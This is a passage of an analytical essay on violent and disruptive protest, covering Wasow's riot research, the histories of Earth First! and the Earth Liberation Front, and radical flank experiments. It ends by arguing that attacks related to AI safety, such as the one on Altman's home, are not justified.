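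*How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) cites a related warning that methods based on location are rarely valid, because places influence one another. A single storm also covers many counties, so the counties are not separate experiments. The rain-based estimates are at least three times as large as those from the ordinary comparison, which is another reason for caution. An effect of about two points is easier to defend and is roughly what Wasow assumed in his simulations.

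Robinson accepted Wasow's figures but objected to judging the riots by whether Humphrey won. Humphrey had supported the Vietnam War, and many rioters had no interest in electing him. Robinson also thought the study drew attention away from the oppression that caused the riots, and noted that Congress passed the Fair Housing Act a week after King's murder. But Wasow points out that conservatives got an anti-riot measure into the same law, which makes the example less clear.

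It is also uncertain how far the results apply today. The political scientist Ryan Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed and that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. Wasow says that fewer violent protests might have had a different effect or none. His estimates therefore can't show how much a single petrol bomb would harm a movement, though extreme tactics have also reduced public support in experiments.

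The study measures the political damage caused by violence, not how to prevent it. Wasow did not compare trained crowds with untrained ones, or marches with and without captains. Knowing about this damage would probably not have stopped many of the rioters, since Robinson describes them as acting out of anger and despair, without a committee to choose their tactics. King could call off the next protest in Albany because he and his colleagues were organising it, but the riots that followed his death had no organisers who could do the same.

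## Earth First! and the Earth Liberation Front

Earth First!, an American environmental movement that began in 1980, had no leader who could call off its protests as King did in Albany. It had no formal membership. Its supporters admired people who took risks, and many of them believed that the survival of life on earth was at stake. The Earth Liberation Front, which grew out of Earth First! in the 1990s, had no meetings or public leaders. Its supporters burned many buildings, though no one is known to have died in the fires.

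### Conservationists who lost patience

Dave Foreman and four other conservationists founded Earth First! because they had become disillusioned with moderate campaigning. Foreman had worked for The Wilderness Society, an established conservation group. According to the Environment & Society Portal, an online archive, he argued when announcing the movement that elections and lobbying had done little to slow the destruction of wilderness. In *Earth First Statement of Principles and Membership Brochure*, Foreman (1980) declared that wilderness has a right to exist for its own sake.

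*Earth First!: Environmental Apocalypse* (Lee, 1995) lists a former president of the Montana Wilderness Association and a former regional representative of Friends of the Earth among the group's early supporters. These people already had the years of experience that 80,000 Hours recommends, and they had concluded from it that caution was failing.

*Earth First 1, no. 1* (1980), Earth First!'s first newsletter, called the group "pure, hard-line, radical" and proposed adding demonstrations and confrontations to lobbying. The group's actions were largely symbolic in its first few years. Foreman later produced a sabotage manual, and activists taught tree spiking at the movement's gatherings. Tree spikers put metal into trees so that cutting them will damage a saw, hoping that companies will leave the trees standing.

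Officially, Earth First! neither condemned nor condoned sabotage. This let cautious supporters and saboteurs stay in the same movement, but a newcomer who attended a workshop on tree spiking could reasonably conclude that the movement approved of it. Tree spiking also endangered the mill workers who stood next to the saws, rather than the managers who decided whether to cut spiked trees.

### The injury at Cloverdale

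On 8 May 1987, George Alexander, aged 23, was sawing a log at Louisiana-Pacific's mill in Cloverdale, California, when the blade hit a large nail and broke. A piece of the blade tore through his face mask, broke his jaw in five places and cut into his jugular vein. A co-worker held the wound together for an hour until an ambulance came.

Judi Bari reconstructed the case in *The Secret History of Tree Spiking* (1993) from conversations with Alexander and his wife and from the sheriff's reports. She became an Earth First! organiser in northern California after Alexander's injury, so she had an interest in clearing the movement, but she also criticised it harshly.

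Louisiana-Pacific's president blamed environmental terrorism, and a local newspaper reported that Earth First! was responsible. Bari thought this was almost certainly wrong, because the local activists were then concerned only with ancient trees and the spiked tree was young. The sheriff suspected a landowner with no known link to the movement. The landowner admitted spiking trees on his own property, where he feared the company would cut them, but his account did not match the nail in the log. The sheriff's office said he failed a lie detector test about spiking trees elsewhere, but such tests are unreliable. Prosecutors never charged anyone. Bari also wondered whether someone had wanted to discredit Earth First!, but she had no evidence.

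The mill may share the blame. Alexander said the blade had been cracked and wobbling for weeks, and that a foreman had told workers to make do because the new blades had not arrived. An undamaged blade might have withstood the nail or broken less violently.

Bari did not think the movement's responsibility depended on who had spiked the tree. Even if a loner did it, he probably got the idea from Foreman's manual, and she wrote that people who advocate a tactic should "be prepared to take responsibility for its results". Foreman told reporters that the injury was unfortunate but that he was more concerned about old forests, owls, wolverines and salmon. Alexander told the press that he opposed tree spiking but didn't like clearcutting either, and he later refused to go on a tour denouncing Earth First!

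### Renouncing a tactic on behalf of nobody

Northern California's activists took almost three years to reject tree spiking, and a mill worker persuaded them to. In March 1990 Gene Lawhorn, a union member from Oregon, spoke alongside Bari at an environmental law conference. He explained that saw guards did not protect workers from flying metal, and he asked Earth First! to renounce the tactic publicly. About 20 activists discussed it with him afterwards and agreed without objection.

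Northern California Earth First! (1990) announced the decision on 11 April at a Louisiana-Pacific mill. The signatories included Bari, the songwriter Darryl Cherney and Mike Roselle, one of the movement's founders. They said Earth First! was "not a membership organization", so they could speak only for their own area. They hoped their influence would lead potential spikers to choose another method.

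The renunciation was limited in other ways. Cherney wrote that it could be revoked, and that activists would keep selling the sabotage manual with a disclaimer and would not condemn most future spikings. Karen Wood, an Oregon activist, circulated notes advising speakers to say "renounce", not "denounce". Cherney and Wood presumably wanted to keep the trust of the people they hoped to persuade. But someone already inclined to spike trees could have taken the mild wording as permission.

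Cherney also prepared an answer to critics, arguing that if the organisers had too little influence to stop tree spiking, nobody could blame them for having encouraged it. This doesn't follow, because it is easier to spread an idea than to withdraw it. Suppose 1,000 people have read a sabotage manual, 60% of them hear about the renunciation, and half of those accept it. The renunciation will then have persuaded only 300 of the 1,000 readers.

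*The Secret History of Tree Spiking, Part 3* (That Green Union Guy, 2015) reports that no Earth First! group outside northwestern California and southern Oregon ever renounced tree spiking, although most did not use it after 1990. The pseudonymous writer strongly favours Bari's side. If the account is right, many activists gave up the tactic without renouncing it, perhaps because of the bad publicity or the fear of arrest.

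Organisers had much more control over events they ran themselves. Redwood Summer, Bari's campaign against logging that summer, banned equipment sabotage as well as tree spiking. In September 1996 about 8,000 people joined a protest against logging by the Pacific Lumber Company, and police arrested roughly 1,000 of them. The company eventually agreed to sell its most valuable groves to California, partly because of pressure from a decade of such protests.

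Foreman left in 1990. The Los Angeles Times article *She May Be Broken, but She Remains Unbowed* attributes his split with the northern Californians to their nonviolence pledge and renunciation of tree spiking. Neither side could expel the other, so the argument continued until one side left.

### Rules for people nobody had met

British activists who found Earth First!'s commitment to nonviolence too strict started the Earth Liberation Front in 1992, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Second Decade (1990-2000)*. Bari later wrote that Earth First! should keep to nonviolent actions and leave violent ones to underground groups like the Front. That division protected people who protested openly, but impatient supporters also learned from it that they could turn to the underground groups.

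The Los Angeles Times (2003) printed the Earth Liberation Front's three guidelines, which were to cause as much damage as possible to those who profit from destroying nature, to educate the public, and to take "all necessary precautions against harming life". The Front also said in a statement that any action within the guidelines could count as a Front action, and that nobody could contact the group. In effect, people joined by carrying out an attack and announcing it in the Front's name.

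Between the mid-1990s and September 2001, at least 20 radical environmentalists in the United States committed arson, burning sport utility vehicles, expensive houses and a Forest Service office. In October 1998, supporters of the Earth Liberation Front set fire to a ski lodge in Vail, Colorado, causing at least $12 million in damage.

The guidelines probably had some effect. Strangers with no commander attacked property for years without a known killing, whereas Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom some radical environmentalists admired, killed three people with bombs. Supporters may have learned from a short public rule which attacks others like them would admire. But people drawn to the Front may already have opposed killing, in which case the guidelines would not have changed their views.

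Luck may also have helped prevent deaths. Even if 50 arsons caused no deaths, the chance of a death in each fire could have been as high as about 6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Arsonists can't be sure that a building is empty, and firefighters have to respond even if it is. The guidelines also conflicted with each other, because the fires that cause the most damage are the hardest to control.

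The Front also couldn't stop anyone from rewriting its rules, because it had no committee to reject a statement and no membership to withdraw from whoever wrote one. After a fire at a Forest Service laboratory in Pennsylvania in 2002, an anonymous statement in the Front's name promised never to harm innocent people but said that its authors would no longer hesitate to use guns where necessary.

The Earth Liberation Front's definition of its actions excluded any attack that deliberately hurt someone. This disowned such attacks in advance, which would have protected the Front's reputation but not the victim. A group can expel someone only if it has something to take away, such as a job, money or an invitation to meetings. The Front could not expel anyone because it offered only a name, which anyone could use by spraying it on a wall.

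Secrecy made the problem worse. Suppose 100 activists are split into cells of five. An informer can identify only four others, compared with 99 in an open group where everyone knows each other. But also, only four people can notice that a member has started talking about murder, and they would have to confess to their own crimes to report it.

### Informers, arrests and lawful activists

Infiltration had damaged Earth First! before the Front existed. An undercover FBI agent joined activists in Arizona in the late 1980s, and prosecutors then accused Foreman and four others of conspiring to sabotage power plants in three states. The defendants accepted a plea bargain but insisted that an agent had instigated the plot. Foreman ended up with a misdemeanour conviction, and the other four went to jail.

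In May 1990, a few weeks after the renunciation, a bomb exploded in Bari's car in Oakland, badly injuring her and also hurting Cherney. The police arrested both of them on suspicion of transporting the bomb, but prosecutors never charged them. In 2002 a federal jury awarded $4.4 million in damages because FBI agents and Oakland police officers had violated Bari's and Cherney's constitutional rights. Bari had died of cancer five years earlier. Nobody has been convicted of the bombing.

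Some activists withdrew because they feared that vigilantes would attack them or that the police would frame them. Fear probably drives away a movement's more cautious supporters first. If a movement of 900 cautious people and 100 who favour sabotage loses only half of the cautious ones, the share favouring sabotage rises from 10% to 18%, although no one has changed their mind. The Environment & Society Portal adds that moderates also drifted away because Earth First!'s journal seemed to endorse arson, and that a growing belief in government repression helped persuade activists to go underground.

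Lewis (2005), an FBI counterterrorism official, told a Senate committee that movements such as the Front were among the most serious domestic terrorism threats. The Independent's *Eco-militants are greatest terrorist threat, warns FBI* reports that the bureau had 150 investigations into 1,200 alleged crimes by environmental and animal rights militants between 1990 and 2004. Some Democrats warned against applying the terrorist label to every environmental group. Their concern was reasonable, since the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2010 that the FBI had classified some investigations of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism cases and had kept others open without enough evidence.

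The most successful prosecutions were narrower. Investigators persuaded Jacob Ferguson, who had taken part in many of the fires, to secretly record his former accomplices. Arrests began in December 2005, and one of the arrested men killed himself in jail. By 2007 ten others had pleaded guilty and received sentences of about three to thirteen years. The arrests may have deterred others, but they did not interrupt this group's campaign, which had ended in 2001. They also showed that a cell's secrecy depends on the loyalty of every former member.

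In another case, an informer made matters worse. In 2008 a judge sentenced Eric McDavid to almost 20 years in prison for plotting sabotage with two other activists. A paid FBI informer had given the group a place to live and encouraged the plot. McDavid was released in 2015 after the government admitted that it had not given his lawyers all the evidence. Lawful activists who hear about such a case may suspect that anyone who proposes something illegal is working for the police, which is a useful precaution. But they may also become reluctant to talk to the police about someone genuinely dangerous.

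### Do extreme groups help moderate ones?

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics than the rest. The "radical flank effect" is the change it causes in support for moderate groups. The effect is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the extremists do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with two online experiments. Participants read about a group that used either peaceful or extreme tactics, and then all read the same description of a moderate group. In the animal rights experiment (1,116 participants), the extreme group blocked traffic, threw animal blood and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment (1,656 participants), the extreme group damaged fossil fuel companies'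 property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Average rating of the moderate group | Other group peaceful | Other group extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

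In both experiments, reading about extreme tactics increased support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. A randomly chosen participant who had read about extreme tactics would support the moderate group more strongly than a randomly chosen participant from the other condition about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, the extreme group lost 0.95 points of support, about four times what the moderates gained. Extreme demands without extreme tactics did not increase support for the moderate group.

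Simpson and colleagues note that their design may favour a positive effect, because people read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. Someone who hears about an arson in March and a peaceful campaign in June may remember only that both concerned the climate. A movement's opponents can also encourage the public to treat all its groups as one.

Surveys about a real campaign found a similar but weaker pattern. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for five days in November 2022. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the research in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked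 to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

The protests probably did not cause all of that rise. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil went with a rise of 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 points, or a third, of the 0.06-point rise in average support. A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest. The survey had no comparison group that had missed the protests, and it may itself have encouraged people to compare the two organisations. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to more support for climate policies.

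Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether radicals increase support for moderates. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented newspaper articles to 485 people in a study about a British university's catering and 455 in a study about fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for moderates in the British study, but in the American one it mainly reduced support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no benefit for a moderate group. It also found that extreme actions reduced people's willingness to join the movement and their support for climate policies, with more extreme actions doing more damage.

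The evidence is more consistent that people dislike activists who use such tactics. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK. Blockades and spray paint could turn participants against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement. But six earlier experiments on other causes, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Willer and Feinberg also worked on those experiments, so the same researchers have found both harm to the cause and a benefit to moderate groups.

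Newer research suggests that any benefit is brief. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to rate 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. They compared the effects of covering Last Generation, which blocked roads, with the effects of covering the more moderate Fridays for Future. Over 30 days, more coverage of Last Generation predicted more favourable articles about the moderates and more favourable comments on left-leaning sites, but less favourable comments on right-leaning sites. None of these patterns lasted over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are unusual, so the study is better evidence about public argument than about the average voter.

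Disruptive protest can also do harm beyond its effect on public opinion. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that Just Stop Oil had not turned the British public against climate policy, although only 16% viewed the group favourably. But the government cited the group's protests to justify new laws against disruptive protest by anyone. In a small survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 of the 250 could describe its demand fairly accurately.

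### From blocked roads to attacks on people

Most of this research concerns blocked roads, paint and damaged property. The climate experiment comes closest to an attack on people, with stones thrown at employees' cars, but the group was fictional and the description mentioned no injuries. None of these studies measured how people would feel about a moderate group after someone had tried to kill an executive. The small benefit might not persist after such an attack, since fear and grief may affect people differently from annoyance at a traffic jam.

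After the attack on Altman's home, the sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts have historically given moderates more credibility. In some support of this, research on the civil rights movement found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations as more radical ones became prominent. But it is hard to separate the radicals' effect from everything else that was changing, and Wasow's study found that violent protests reduced votes for the Democrats. A moderate leader might gain donations or a meeting with a minister while the cause's political allies lose an election.

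The benefit also depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Social Change Lab suggests the benefit may be greatest in large movements with clearly distinct factions. The AI safety community is much smaller, and many people could not say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI. A prompt disavowal may help by making the difference clear, though Simpson and colleagues did not test this.

Moderate groups should be careful not to welcome the contrast with extremists. An organiser who thinks an extremist makes the group look reasonable has less reason to report a threat, and someone planning an attack may take the same research as evidence that the attack would help the cause. Even a guaranteed gain of about four points on a 100-point scale would not justify trying to kill someone.
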